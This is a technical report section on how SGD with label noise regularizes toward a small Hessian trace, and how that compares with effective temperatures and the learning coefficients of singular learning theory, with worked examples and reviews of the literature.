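The argument so far assumes Σ = δ²H, which can fail when some labels are noisier than others. Suppose a network has two outputs, uv₁ and uv₂, with targets 0.1 and 1. The Hessian trace on the zero-loss solutions is v₁² + v₂² + 2u², and its minimum is about 2.84. If both labels have errors of the same size, SGD settles at that minimum. If only the first label is noisy, each step changes u² − v₁² − v₂² by η²δ²(v₁² − u²) on average, and the motion stops only when u² = v₁², where the trace is 10.3. A run that started at the minimum would therefore move to a solution with more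 than three times the trace.

For linear networks, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) proves that the final sharpness doesn't depend on the starting point, that it is minimal under isotropic label noise, and that it grows as the noise becomes unbalanced. The preference for a small trace is therefore specific to isotropic label noise, and real labelling errors are rarely equally common for all outputs.

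### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, so a steady gradient eventually produces steps 1/(1 − β) times as large. Without momentum, the drift along the valley takes about 1/η² steps. In *Flatter, Faster*, Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022) find that momentum reduces this to about (1 − β)²/η², which makes the drift 100 times as fast at the common value β = 0.9. Damian and colleagues report that momentum strengthens the regularizer by 1/(1 − β), a factor of 10. The two results agree because descent on the regularized loss is also 10 times as fast, for a combined factor of 100.

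Whether momentum offers a real gain depends on what it is compared with. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) compares it with plain SGD at learning rate η/(1 − β) and proves that both have the same limiting flow along the valley, with the same destination and speed. Momentum can still help when plain SGD would be unstable at that larger rate. At η = 0.001 and β = 0.99, the equivalent plain rate is 0.1, which is unstable if any Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 20, while SGD with momentum remains stable for eigenvalues up to nearly 4,000.

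Too much momentum slows the drift again, because the jitter then takes about 1/(1 − β) steps to settle. Cowsik and colleagues set this settling time equal to the drift time and get 1 − β proportional to η^(2/3). At η = 0.001, ignoring constants, this gives β = 0.99 and makes both times around 100 steps, compared with a million steps for the drift without momentum. Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this setting, because it requires 1 − β to shrink more slowly than the equivalent plain learning rate.

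Cowsik and colleagues checked the rule in a two-layer linear network with zero labels, whose weights should decay exponentially to the origin. The best momentum followed the predicted power law, with a constant of about 0.2 compared with the theoretical 0.17. They then took a ResNet-18 that already fitted CIFAR-10 and looked for the momentum that gave the best test accuracy after a fixed number of epochs with label noise. The fitted exponent was 0.66, in agreement with the theory. This supports the theory's account of speed in a real network, though the experiment used test accuracy as a proxy for how far SGD had moved along the valley.

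### An ℓ1 penalty and a singular endpoint

The clearest case of what a small trace means is linear regression with squared parameters. The output on example i is Σⱼ zᵢⱼwⱼ, an ordinary linear model with weights wⱼ, but SGD trains uⱼ and vⱼ with wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². Suppose all the inputs zᵢⱼ are +1 or −1. On the zero-loss solutions

tr H = 4 Σⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

For a given wⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two is zero, where it equals |wⱼ|. SGD moves toward this minimum by the same mechanism as in the uv model. With one example per step, an update multiplies uⱼ by 1 − 2ηrzᵢⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + 2ηrzᵢⱼ, so it multiplies their product by 1 − 4η²r², and label noise keeps r away from zero. Once all the products are negligible, the trace is 4 Σ|wⱼ|, four times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The drift therefore moves SGD toward the weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that fit the data.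 Minimizing this norm is a standard way to find a sparse solution.

For example, take four features and the three inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), all with target 1. The weights that fit are (1 + s, −s, −s, s) for any s. Their ℓ1 norm is |1 + s| + 3|s|, which is smallest at s = 0, so the drift moves the weights toward (1, 0, 0, 0), which uses a single feature. Gradient descent from large, balanced starting values instead ends near the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼) at s = −¼ and uses all four features.

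HaoChen and colleagues (2021) proved the first result of this kind, for weights of the form wⱼ = uⱼ² and a true weight vector w* of zeros and ones. According to Li and colleagues, that proof needed about κ² examples to recover κ nonzero weights and a three-phase learning-rate schedule. Li and colleagues reduce this to about κ log d examples for d features, with a constant learning rate and almost any starting point. Gradient descent in the large-start regime has an expected error of at least (1 − n/d)‖w*‖² with n examples. For 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, that is at least 90% of the error of always predicting zero. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) recount in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* that Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2022) independently proved sparse recovery in the same kind of model.

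The penalty depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives that, under label noise, Adam's drift stops where the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of H is stationary along the valley. In the squared-parameter model this sum is 2Σ(|uⱼ| + |vⱼ|), or 2Σ√|wⱼ| when one of each pair is zero. This penalty favours sparse weights more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does.

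The sparse solution is a singular point. Li and colleagues' theorem covers only the region where every uⱼ and vⱼ is nonzero, and all the resting points of the flow lie on the boundary of that region. In the limit, SGD approaches these points without reaching them, and Li and colleagues needed a separate argument to show that the flow doesn't settle at a worse boundary point. In the four-feature example, the Hessian has rank 3 at a typical solution. At (1, 0, 0, 0), only u₁ is nonzero, so every output gradient points along u₁ and the rank falls to 1.

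### Identical neurons

In two-layer networks, a small trace can also mean duplicated neurons. Blanc and colleagues study a tanh network of any width trained on one example. At a local minimum of the trace, each hidden neuron is either dead, with zero activation and zero outgoing weight, or belongs to one of two groups that are mirror images of each other.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove a stronger result for larger datasets. Their network has m neurons with outgoing weights fixed at 1, and its output on input xᵢ is Σⱼ φ(θⱼ·xᵢ). They assume that the inputs have unit length and are linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. They also assume that the activation φ has positive first and third derivatives, as φ(a) = a³ + a does. Linear independence lets each example be treated separately. For one example, let aⱼ = θⱼ·xᵢ be the input to neuron j. Up to a constant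 factor, the trace is the sum of φ′(aⱼ)² over the neurons, and fitting the data fixes the sum of φ(aⱼ). At a constrained minimum, the gradients of these two sums are proportional, so φ″(aⱼ) is the same for every neuron. Since the third derivative is positive, φ″ is strictly increasing, so all the aⱼ are equal.

All neurons therefore have the same pre-activation on a given training input, θⱼ·xᵢ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m). Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that the flow reaches this solution from every starting point, which neither the theorem of Damian and colleagues nor the general limit theorem shows. With a small enough learning rate, SGD takes about log(1/ε)/(η²δ²) steps to come within ε of this solution. The theorem doesn't apply when there are more examples than input dimensions, but in their experiments the neurons still gathered into a few clusters. The theorem's assumptions also exclude ReLU and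 tanh.

Training both layers makes the analysis much harder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, do it for a linear network with output Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x). One step changes ‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ² by exactly

η²r²(aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ·x)²).

In a wide network with standard random weights, the aᵢ start tiny, so the second term dominates and the first-layer weights shrink. After a number of steps proportional to 1/(η²δ²), every neuron has left the "lazy" regime, in which weights barely move and the network acts like a fixed linear model. In a second phase, the neurons align with the weight vector of the true linear function.

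Both phases are consistent with a falling trace. For inputs with uncorrelated, unit-variance entries in d dimensions, the trace is ‖W‖² + d‖a‖², where W has rows wᵢ. Random weights make the first term large, and at the smallest trace every wᵢ is a multiple of the true weight vector. The theorem's conditions are far from practice, since the learning rate must be below C^(−96) for a sufficiently large constant C. Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or weight decay, and flipping 5 to 20% of labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The noise was present from the start, so these runs don't show whether the gain came from the drift along fitted solutions or from earlier effects.

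### The learning coefficient along the drift

Li and colleagues' limit theorem applies only to smooth valleys where the Hessian has constant rank. λ and m are the same at every point in such a valley, so the drift moves SGD between points with the same λ. The free energy changes along the drift only through its log-determinant term, which depends on the product of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues, whereas the trace is their sum.

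In Gatmiry and colleagues' network, the drift makes differing neurons respond identically without changing λ, the learning coefficient of the training loss. Because φ′ is positive and the inputs are linearly independent, the output gradients are linearly independent at every solution. With 20 training examples, λ is therefore 10 whether the 100 neurons all differ or all respond identically.

In the four-feature regression, λ stays at 3/2 even at the singular endpoints, where the theorem stops applying. When the loss is below ε, w lies in a tube of width about √ε around the line of solutions, and the tube's volume in the space of w is proportional to ε^(3/2). Passing to u and v multiplies the density by a factor like log(1/|wⱼ|) near wⱼ = 0, but the integral of these factors along the line is finite, so V(ε) still scales as ε^(3/2). The sparse solution therefore has λ = 3/2 and m = 1, like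 its neighbours, although the rank of the Hessian drops from 3 to 1 there.

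## Does SGD have a temperature where its noise vanishes?

Under label noise, the size of SGD's fluctuations across a valley does not depend on how steep the walls are, whereas at a fixed temperature it would. The tempered-posterior view requires SGD to have a fixed temperature near the degenerate points that singular learning theory studies, but the noise often vanishes there.

### A temperature for each direction

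In a Boltzmann distribution with temperature τ, a direction with curvature h has variance τ/h. Variance times curvature is therefore τ in every direction, and each direction adds τ/2 to the average loss, a result called equipartition. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the same value for Langevin noise in a one-dimensional bowl as the step size shrinks. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) applies equipartition to SGD, with an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate η times the variance of the gradient noise. This gives a single temperature only if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

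Suppose instead that Σ = cH, as with label noise at a zero-loss point, where c = δ². In a quadratic bowl, SGD's stationary covariance is then (Tc/2)I. Ziyin and colleagues get the same isotropic spread for linear regression with noisy labels, at small learning rates and large batches, from an exact calculation of the minibatch noise. Multiplying the variance by the curvature gives the temperature of a direction:

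τ(h) = Tch/2.

With η = 0.1, B = 100 and c = 0.2, a direction with h = 1 has temperature 0.0001, like a posterior computed from 10,000 examples. A direction with h = 0.001 has temperature 0.0000001, like a posterior computed from 10 million. At h = 0 there is no noise and no restoring force, so to first order the parameter stays where it was.

The stationary density in this bowl is exp(−|w|²/(Tc)), which does not depend on the curvatures. A Boltzmann density exp(−βL) would match it only if βhᵢ = 2/(Tc) for every curvature hᵢ, which no single β can satisfy unless all the curvatures are equal.

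At a single temperature τ, the average excess loss is λτ, since a quadratic direction contributes τ/2 and a w⁴ direction τ/4. With Σ = cH, it is (Tc/4) tr H. For example, at a minimum with 100 directions of curvature 1 and 10,000 of curvature 0.001, the flatter directions account for 99% of the excess loss at a single temperature, but only 9% with Σ = cH. The average excess loss can therefore be used to estimate λ for a Langevin sampler, and the trace of the Hessian for SGD with label noise.

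Unequal temperatures do not always cause probability to flow. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) proves for a quadratic model that SGD is reversible (it looks the same run forward or backward) exactly when the curvature and noise matrices commute. If the curvature matrix is H and the noise matrix is cH, they commute, so the process is reversible even though each curvature has its own temperature. SGD is not reversible in the models of *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023), where the noise covariance differs markedly from the Hessian and probability keeps circulating in the steady state.

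### Densities when the noise varies with position

In one dimension, the balance that gave the double-well density gives a stationary density for any loss and any noise:

p(w) ∝ (1/Σ(w)) exp(−(2/T) ∫ L′(w)/Σ(w) dw).

The quantity TΣ(w)/2 acts as a local temperature. The same rise in loss lowers the probability density less where the noise is strong, and the factor 1/Σ raises the density where the noise is weak. The density reduces to the Boltzmann form only when Σ is constant.

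For example, the earlier model with output w² and labels ±δ has clean loss ½w⁴ and Σ = 4δ²w². The formula gives w^(−2) exp(−w²/(2Tδ²)), whose integral diverges at zero, so all the probability is at w = 0. With constant noise σ², the same loss gives exp(−w⁴/(Tσ²)), whose width is about T^(1/4). The learning coefficient λ is 1/4 in both cases, but only the second has a temperature. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) proves that SGD can also settle into non-Gaussian distributions around flat minima in several dimensions.

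In many dimensions, the stationary distribution usually has no closed formula. According to *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026), for small steps it behaves like exp(−V/η), where V depends on both the loss L and the noise. The lowest point of V need not be the lowest point of L. Among several global minima of V, the distribution favours those where V is flat, which may not be where L is flat. In the quadratic bowl with Σ = cH, V is B|w|²/c, so its curvature does not depend on how steep the loss is.

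Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solve linear regression exactly for one weight v. Write the loss as ½(vx − y)². (They omit the ½, so the same density has half the T in their notation.) If x is a standard normal variable and y is kx plus an error of variance σ², the noise is Σ(v) = σ² + 2(v − k)², and the density is

p(v) ∝ (σ² + 2(v − k)²)^(−1 − 1/(2T)).

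Close to v = k and at small T, the density is a Gaussian with temperature Tσ²/2, as the isotropic model predicts. Farther out, it falls as a power of the distance, |v − k|^(−2 − 1/T), because the noise grows with the error. A larger T makes the tail heavier, and at T = 1 the average squared error becomes infinite. For other inputs, the 1/T in the exponent is multiplied by 2E[x²]/Var(x²). If σ = 0, the density has infinite weight at v = k and SGD converges there.

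Adding a second layer changes the answer, though the model computes the same functions. With v = uw and both factors trained, the tail of the density falls as v^(−7/2) at every noise level. T instead affects the density near v = 0, where it behaves like v^(k/(T(2k² + σ²)) − 3/2). Above T = 2k/(2k² + σ²), the integral of the density diverges and the model collapses to zero. For k = σ = 1 this happens at T = 2/3. The variance of v shrinks toward zero as T rises toward this threshold, as Ziyin, Li and Ueda point out, whereas raising a temperature would increase the variance.

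### Noise proportional to the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a more general rule for the squared loss. The gradient on example i is its residual times ∇fᵢ, and the squared residual is 2ℓᵢ. If the losses ℓᵢ are uncorrelated with the matrices ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, averaging over examples gives

Σ(w) ≈ 2L(w)H

near a minimum. The label-noise result is the special case in which the loss on the noisy labels is ½δ². The temperature of a direction is now TL(w)h. If the training loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001, every direction cools by a factor of 100, even though η/B has not changed. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) treats η/B itself as the temperature, on the assumption that a stationary solution exists.

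To find the stationary density, Mori and colleagues use a clock that advances in proportion to the loss. In this clock the noise covariance is constant, at 2TH, and the force is −∇ log L instead of −∇L. If all the nonzero curvatures equal h, the density in the new clock is L^(−1/(Th)). In ordinary time, a run spends longer where the clock is slow, which contributes another factor of 1/L:

p(w) ∝ L(w)^(−φ), with φ = 1 + 1/(Th).

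For one weight, this also gives a power-law tail, |w|^(−2φ). In the regression example with h = 1, we can compare this tail with the exact solution.

| T | Exact tail exponent, 2 + 1/T | Exponent from L^(−φ), 2 + 2/T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |

The approximation underestimates the noise far from the minimum, where it gives σ² + (v − k)² instead of σ² + 2(v − k)². Near the minimum the formulas agree. The underestimate arises because the loss and the output gradient are correlated, since both are large for inputs with a large x. In a simulated regression, Mori and colleagues fitted φ to 10,000 samples and found fair agreement except at a learning rate of 1. This is a weak test of the tail because such a fit mostly reflects the bulk of the distribution.

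They also tested the rule on neural networks. In a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, total noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on. In a third network, the eigenvalues of the exact and approximate noise matrices had matching distributions, except for the extremely small ones. This supports the rule for steep directions but provides little evidence about nearly flat ones.

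The loss ratio, rather than the loss difference, determines how easily SGD escapes from a minimum under this noise. If the minimum has loss L₀, the barrier has loss L₁, and n directions curve while the rest are flat, the escape rate is proportional to

(L₁/L₀)^(−(1/(Th) + 1 − n/2)),

where h is the curvature along the escape path. At L₀ = 0 there is no noise and no escape. For such a minimum n/2 is λ, so SGD leaves a minimum with a higher λ sooner if everything else is equal. A preference for low λ can therefore arise without a temperature. In a small network, measured times to reach a given loss fitted the formula with h = 95.6 and n = 9, though Mori and colleagues chose n = 9 to fit, after estimating about 10 from the Hessian. They also assume that SGD doesn't move at all along the flat directions, so the formula cannot describe a w⁴ minimum or motion along a valley.

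### Could one coefficient be enough?

Supporters of the tempered posterior can accept this and still argue that one coefficient is enough for late training. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, who start from noise proportional to the Hessian, point out that most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero, so a low-rank matrix describes the noise well. They appeal to homogenization, a technique from the study of diffusion in materials. If the diffusion coefficient changes rapidly over short distances, a particle that travels much farther behaves as if the coefficient were a smooth average. They intend the temperature to hold only at this coarse scale.

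However, homogenization averages over positions and generally still produces a matrix. If the same direction is flat throughout a region, its temperature stays low after averaging. The average is close to a single number only if the flat and steep directions rotate often enough for each direction to be steep part of the time. The standard theory also requires the diffusion coefficient to stay above some positive value, a condition that fails where the noise vanishes.

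Low rank doesn't give SGD a single temperature either. SGD could have one temperature across the steep directions, but only if their curvatures or noise strengths happened to balance. In the flat directions its temperature would be close to zero, whereas a tempered posterior spreads most widely there.

### Variance times curvature

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes that noise counts as a temperature in the theory of escape only if it is isotropic, is the same at every point including the minima, and produces the Boltzmann distribution of the loss. It concludes that none of SGD's effective temperatures meets this standard. Anisotropic noise fails the first condition by definition, so it is more informative to measure how much the temperature differs between eigenvectors of the Hessian. To do this, one can track the weights late in training, project them onto these eigenvectors, and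 multiply each variance by the matching eigenvalue. If there were a single temperature, the product would be the same for every eigenvector.

*How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) found early evidence against this. Among the principal components of the weight trajectory, sharper directions had more variance, whereas equilibrium predicts less. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarises the result as a variance proportional to F^(−4), where F is the width of the valley at a fixed loss. For a quadratic valley, F is proportional to h^(−1/2), so the variance grows like h² and the temperature like h³.

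A later experiment with Hessian eigenvectors found a weaker but still large effect. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that using the principal components of a short trajectory introduces artefacts. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with 137,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained it for another 20,000 steps and projected its weights onto the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

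Above a crossover curvature, the variance was roughly constant, as Σ = cH predicts, so the temperature was proportional to h. Below it, the variance was proportional to about h^1.08, so a direction ten times flatter had about a tenth of the variance, whereas at the same temperature it would have had ten times as much. Its temperature was therefore roughly 100 times lower.

The extra cooling comes from sampling without replacement. Each epoch uses every example once, so the noise over an epoch adds up to nearly zero. A steep direction forgets each kick long before the epoch ends. A flat direction remembers the whole epoch, and the kicks cancel. With momentum β and n training examples, the crossover is at

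h = 3(1 − β)/(Tn),

or about 0.43 in this experiment. A larger batch lowers T and so raises the crossover, leaving more directions in the range where the temperature falls like h². The large batches that Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume therefore make the temperatures less equal when SGD samples in epochs.

The relation Σ = cH is uncertain in the steepest directions. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, computed thousands of the largest eigenvalues of Σ and H and found that they sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, even near minima. Earlier checks had covered only the small eigenvalues. Finite steps add another distortion. In a bowl with isotropic noise, the average excess loss in a direction of curvature h is τ/(2 − ηh), so it is twice as large at ηh = 1 as in a very flat direction. For networks whose output does not change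 when the weights are rescaled, *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* needed separate temperatures for different curvatures and a further correction to account for the measured gradients and weight norms.

Kühn and Rosenow's measurement does not fully rule out the coarse-grained view. Because the weights were still drifting, the researchers subtracted a steady drift before computing variances, and they warn that over longer periods the variance in flat directions could exceed their prediction. The slowest fluctuations lasted about seven epochs, a large part of the 20 they observed. They also did not measure the flattest 132,000 directions. A sharper test would start many runs from one checkpoint, follow them for increasingly long periods at several batch sizes, and check whether variance times curvature becomes more equal across directions. If this product does not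 become more equal, one temperature cannot describe SGD at the coarse scale either.

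## Can second-order regularization detect higher-order degeneracy?

Even without a single temperature, SGD could end up where the posterior does if the quantity its noise lowers decreases together with the learning coefficient λ. At zero loss, label noise lowers the Hessian trace, which contains only second derivatives, whereas λ depends on how the loss grows at every order. For example, w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum, so they have the same trace but different values of λ.

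### Trace against determinant

The trace and the free energy can rank two minima differently even when λ is the same. For example, two minima may each have two curved directions and be exactly flat in all the others, so that λ = 1 at both.

| Nonzero Hessian eigenvalues | Trace | Determinant | ½ log of the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.01 | 4.01 | 0.04 | −1.61 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

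The second minimum has the smaller trace, but the first has the smaller determinant and therefore the lower free energy. A small patch around the first has five times the posterior weight of an equal patch around the second.

Halving any eigenvalue lowers the free energy by ½ log 2, about 0.35. Halving the eigenvalue of 4 lowers the trace by 2, but halving the eigenvalue of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.005. The trace therefore depends almost entirely on the steepest directions, while degeneracy concerns the flattest ones.

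Suppose a valley connects the two minima, with eigenvalues 4^s and 0.01^s at distance s along it, where s = 0 at the second minimum and s = 1 at the first. The log-determinant falls at a constant rate as s grows, so isotropic noise drives SGD toward s = 1 from every point. The trace is smallest near s = 0.2, where the eigenvalues are 1.32 and 0.40, so label noise moves SGD there from either end.

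Wei and Schwab (2019) had already described both tendencies in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*. They showed that SGD in a degenerate valley lowers the trace on average, and that isotropic noise acting only in the curved directions lowers the determinant, so the determinant can fall without noise along the valley. As in the limit theorem of Li and colleagues, which function of the eigenvalues decreases depends on the shape of the noise.

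The disagreement gets worse as a direction becomes degenerate. As an eigenvalue h shrinks to zero, the pull from isotropic noise grows without bound, but the trace falls by only h.

### A ladder of degenerate points

A model with one parameter θ, output θ^k and target 0 isolates the effect of higher-order degeneracy. Its clean loss is ½θ^(2k), so λ = 1/(2k), which falls as k rises. For every k ≥ 2, the second derivative at θ = 0, which is also the Hessian trace, is zero. The finite-learning-rate regularizer of Damian and colleagues also depends only on the Hessian eigenvalues, so it too is zero there for all these k.

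The motion of SGD does depend on k, but a lower λ makes it slower. With label errors of ±δ and one example per step, the update is

θ ← θ − ηkθ^(2k−1) ± ηδkθ^(k−1).

Near θ = 0, the clean gradient (the middle term) is much smaller than the noise (the last term). For k = 1, the noise doesn't depend on θ, so θ never stops fluctuating.

For k = 2 the noise multiplies θ by 1 + 2ηδ or 1 − 2ηδ. One step of each kind multiplies it by 1 − 4η²δ², so a typical run approaches zero like e^(−2η²δ²t) after t steps. Chen and colleagues call this noise-driven attraction stochastic collapse. It also explains the sparse-recovery result for squared weights that HaoChen and colleagues proved in *Shape Matters* (2020). The clean gradient multiplies θ by 1 − 2ηθ² per step, so the noise shrinks θ faster than the gradient does once θ² is below ηδ². The theorem in *Shape Matters* accordingly requires ηδ² to be large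 enough relative to the gradient. The starting scale τ can be arbitrarily large if the noise level is at least of order τ²d², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features.

For k ≥ 3 the noise fades faster than θ itself. Leaving out the clean gradient, the SDE is dθ = √T δkθ^(k−1) dW. The variable z = θ^(−(k−2)) grows as θ falls, and Itô's formula (the chain rule for random processes) gives

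dz = (a²/2) · ((k − 1)/(k − 2)) · dt/z + a dW, with a = k(k − 2)δ√T.

This is a Bessel process, as on the crossing valleys, but here its dimension is 2 + 1/(k − 2). For k = 3 the dimension is 3, so 1/θ behaves like the distance of a three-dimensional Brownian motion from the origin. A Bessel process of dimension above 2 tends to infinity and typically grows like √t, so θ falls to zero like t^(−1/(2k−4)).

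The last column of the table gives the average number of steps θ takes to fall from 0.01 to 0.001 when η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, ignoring the clean gradient.

| k | λ | Approach to zero | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | none, θ keeps jittering | – |
| 2 | 1/4 | e^(−2η²δ²t) | 46,000 |
| 3 | 1/6 | t^(−1/2) | 1.5 billion |
| 4 | 1/8 | t^(−1/4) | 250 trillion |

Noise still speeds up convergence for every k > 1 in the table, because the clean gradient alone gives the slower rate t^(−1/(2k−2)). Zero also remains attractive for every k ≥ 2, by the definition that Chen and colleagues use. Without the gradient, the expected value of θ doesn't change from step to step, so a run that starts at θ₀ has probability θ₀/ε of ever reaching a larger value ε, whatever k is. Their sufficient condition doesn't cover this attraction when k ≥ 3, because it requires the noise variance to have positive curvature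 at the invariant set.

### One line that SGD follows and one where it stops

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* extends the question to a line of minima that contains a more degenerate point. The model is f = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in two parameters, the input x is a standard normal variable and the label y is noise unrelated to x. The best predictor therefore has Q = 0, and the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of Q².

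The gradient on a batch is r∇Q, where r is the batch average of x(Qx − y). r has mean zero and variance 1/B where Q = 0. The single number Q can't fit thousands of random labels, so the noise persists. It has the same covariance as label noise with δ = 1.

For each loss, the researchers started 1,000 runs from random points and compared the results after 5,000 steps with the Bayesian posterior. They report a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01 for the second loss.

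| Loss | Q | ∇Q on the line w₁ = 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | (w₁² + w₂²)w₁ | (w₂², 0) | runs move along the line toward the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² | (0, 0) | runs stay where they meet the line |

With the first loss, the runs slowed down as they neared the origin and didn't reach it within 5,000 steps, so their distribution still differed from the posterior. The post conjectures that both distributions would shrink to the origin given unlimited time. With the second loss, each run's distance from the origin stayed constant, although no barrier separated the run from the origin.

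Both results follow from ∇Q, since every step is a multiple of it. On the first line, ∇Q points sideways, so a batch pushes the run off the line. Once it is off, ∇Q also has a component 2w₁w₂ along the line, and the run zigzags toward the origin. To measure the movement, approximate Q by w₁w₂² near the line. To first order in η, a step leaves w₂² − 2w₁² unchanged. To second order, a step that starts on the line changes it by −2η²r²w₂⁴. Since r² averages 1/B, w₂ moves by

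−(η²/B) w₂³

per step. The label-noise limit theorem gives the same drift, because tr H = w₂⁴ on this line.

On the second line, ∇Q is zero in every direction, so each point of the line is an invariant set. Near the line, Q is about w₁²w₂². A step leaves w₂² − w₁² unchanged to first order, and the second-order change is proportional to w₁², so movement along the line shrinks toward zero as the run approaches it. The clean gradient alone brings a run near w₂ = 1 to about w₁ = 0.07 in 5,000 steps at η = 0.01. From there, to first order, the run can move only about another 0.0025 along the line.

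On the first line, isotropic noise would instead produce a drift of −2/w₂ in rescaled time, as in the crossing-valley example, because the loss is w₁²w₂⁴ near the line. When w₂ falls from 1 to 0.1, this drift becomes ten times stronger, while the trace drift becomes a thousand times weaker.

The trace drift is also slow in absolute terms. At the settings given for the second loss, 1/w₂² grows by 0.00001 per step, so a run that starts at w₂ = 1 would reach only 0.98 after 5,000 steps and would need 300,000 steps to reach 0.5. The post used momentum for its plots of distance from the origin but doesn't give the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.9, the drift would be 100 times as fast, and w₂ would reach about 0.41 after 5,000 steps. For large t, w₂ falls like t^(−1/2), the same power as for θ³, because Q is of degree three at the origin.

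The post argues that Σ is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point, so SGD has no noise along degenerate directions and can't move along them. The first experiment shows that this holds only to first order. The w₂ direction is exactly flat and receives no noise on the line, yet the runs move along w₂. SGD stops only where the curvature across the line is also zero.

The post also reports experiments with one parameter and two separate minima, at −w₀ and +w₀. For the loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, with w₀ = 1.8, a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, almost all of 10,000 runs ended at the more degenerate minimum, +w₀, within 500 steps. The sharpness of the minimum at −w₀ explains these escapes better than the lower λ at +w₀ (1/4 against 1/2). The curvature at −w₀ is 16w₀⁴, or 168, so ηh is 1.68, not far below the value of 2 at which gradient descent becomes unstable without any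 noise. The escapes also needed a learning rate above about 0.007 and w₀ above 1.6, while batch size had only a small effect.

For (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, where λ is 1/6 at w₀ and 1/4 at −w₀, no run escaped from −w₀, because Q has a double root there and the gradient vanishes on every batch. More runs finished at w₀ than at −w₀, but only because the basin of w₀ is wider and more runs started in it.

### The learning coefficients on the two lines

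The post treats the origin as more degenerate than the rest of the line for both losses, and interprets the second experiment as a case where SGD and the posterior differ. The size of that difference depends on λ and m, which the post doesn't compute at the origin. The calculation in this subsection is original to this report.

The tool is a blow-up, a change of coordinates that replaces the origin with the set of directions through it. Put w₁ = uv and w₂ = v. An area element dw₁dw₂ becomes |v| du dv, and the two losses become

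u²v⁶(1 + u²)² and u⁴v⁸(1 + u²)².

The factor (1 + u²)² is never zero and can be ignored. The rest is a product of powers, and Larsson states the general rule for such products. If the loss contains the factor y^(2k) and the area element contains |y|^h, the coordinate y contributes (h + 1)/(2k). The coefficient λ at a point is the smallest contribution among the coordinates that vanish there, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum together.

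| Loss | Contribution of u (the line) | Contribution of v (the origin) | λ and m on the line | λ and m at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 | 2/6 = 1/3 | 1/2, 1 | 1/3, 1 |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 | 2/8 = 1/4 | 1/4, 1 | 1/4, 2 |

These coordinates miss only the direction w₂ = 0. The substitution w₁ = v, w₂ = uv covers it and gives nothing smaller.

For the first loss, SGD moves toward a point with a lower λ, as the posterior does. For the second, λ is 1/4 everywhere on the line, including the origin. The runs that stayed on the line therefore missed a higher multiplicity, which affects the free energy only through a log log n term.

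The posterior does concentrate at the origin for the second loss, but extremely slowly. Its weight at w₂ is proportional to 1/|w₂| down to about |w₂| = n^(−1/8), so the total weight near the origin grows only like log n. If w₂ ranges from −1 to 1 and we ignore constants, n must reach about 10¹⁶ before half of the weight lies within 0.1 of the origin. For the first loss, the weight is proportional to 1/w₂², and the share farther than any fixed distance from the origin shrinks like n^(−1/6).

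The contrast with isotropic noise still holds after the correction. Under isotropic noise, the drift on the second line would be −1/w₂, which gives a Bessel process of dimension 0, so the limiting motion ends at the origin. SGD on the same loss can't move from any point on the line.

A slightly different loss, Q² with Q = (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², gives the example missing from the post. The gradient ∇Q again vanishes on the whole line w₁ = 0, so every point on the line traps SGD. The blow-up turns the loss into u⁴v¹² times a positive factor, so λ is 1/4 on the line away from the origin and 2/12 = 1/6 at the origin. The posterior odds in favour of the origin therefore grow as a power of n.

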